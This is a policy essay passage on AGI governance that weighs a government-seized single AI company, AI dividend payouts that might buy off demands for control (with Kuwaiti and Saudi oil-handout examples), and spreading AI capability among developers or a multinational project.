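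Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up governing the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can take it over. That is reassuring only if the government's own power is limited. Under the single-company plan, officials would already have closed or merged all the alternatives, so whoever seized the company would control the country's entire AGI effort. Spreading the shares among a billion people would not make the seizure any harder, though it might make it less popular.

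### Payouts in place of control

Payments could also weaken demands for a say in how AI develops. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite sometimes pays the poor to avoid sharing power with them. A developer or government could use AI dividends the same way. Recipients might also see any restriction on AI as a cut in their income. If a household got $1,000 a year from an AI fund, a safety rule that delayed half of that year's profits would reduce its payment by $500.

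Oil states have tried to prevent unrest with handouts and public spending, with mixed results. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's ruler announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark a national anniversary. That November, protesters stormed the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending in early 2011 and had much less unrest, but it also banned protests and expanded its security forces.

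AI dividends could discourage recipients from opposing whoever controls the AI, though nobody has yet paid one large enough to show its effect on voters. The risk seems greatest with non-voting shares or cash, because recipients would have something to lose and no say over the AI. Payments might instead strengthen opposition if they gave people the time and money to organise. Designers could reduce the risk by granting votes or vetoes before payments begin, while the public still has the leverage to insist on them.

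### Spreading capability instead

Spreading AI itself more directly affects who can overpower whom. If five developers have models of similar strength, four of them can help a government detect and resist an attack by the fifth. Five investors who own equal parts of one developer have no models of their own to resist with. As Bostrom describes, competition also leaves each developer less time for caution.

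A joint project of several governments might avoid some of that pressure while still dividing control. Forethought favours one led by democracies, because the other members could oppose any that became authoritarian. Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Bostrom objects that such a project would be slow to set up, and that staff from many countries would make its secrets hard to protect. The project also wouldn't stop anyone from building a competitor unless all the countries capable of building one agreed not to.

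Shares are much easier to arrange, because investors can buy them under existing law while governments are still negotiating a treaty. They could also make a treaty more attractive by giving countries without a leading developer some of the profits. But a country that wants protection from a sole controller would do better to insist on a working copy of the model and the data centres to run it. Forethought suggests that countries might get a copy of the leading model by threatening war or withholding parts essential for making chips. A shareholder's strongest threats are to sell, which requires a working market, or to sue, which requires a working court.
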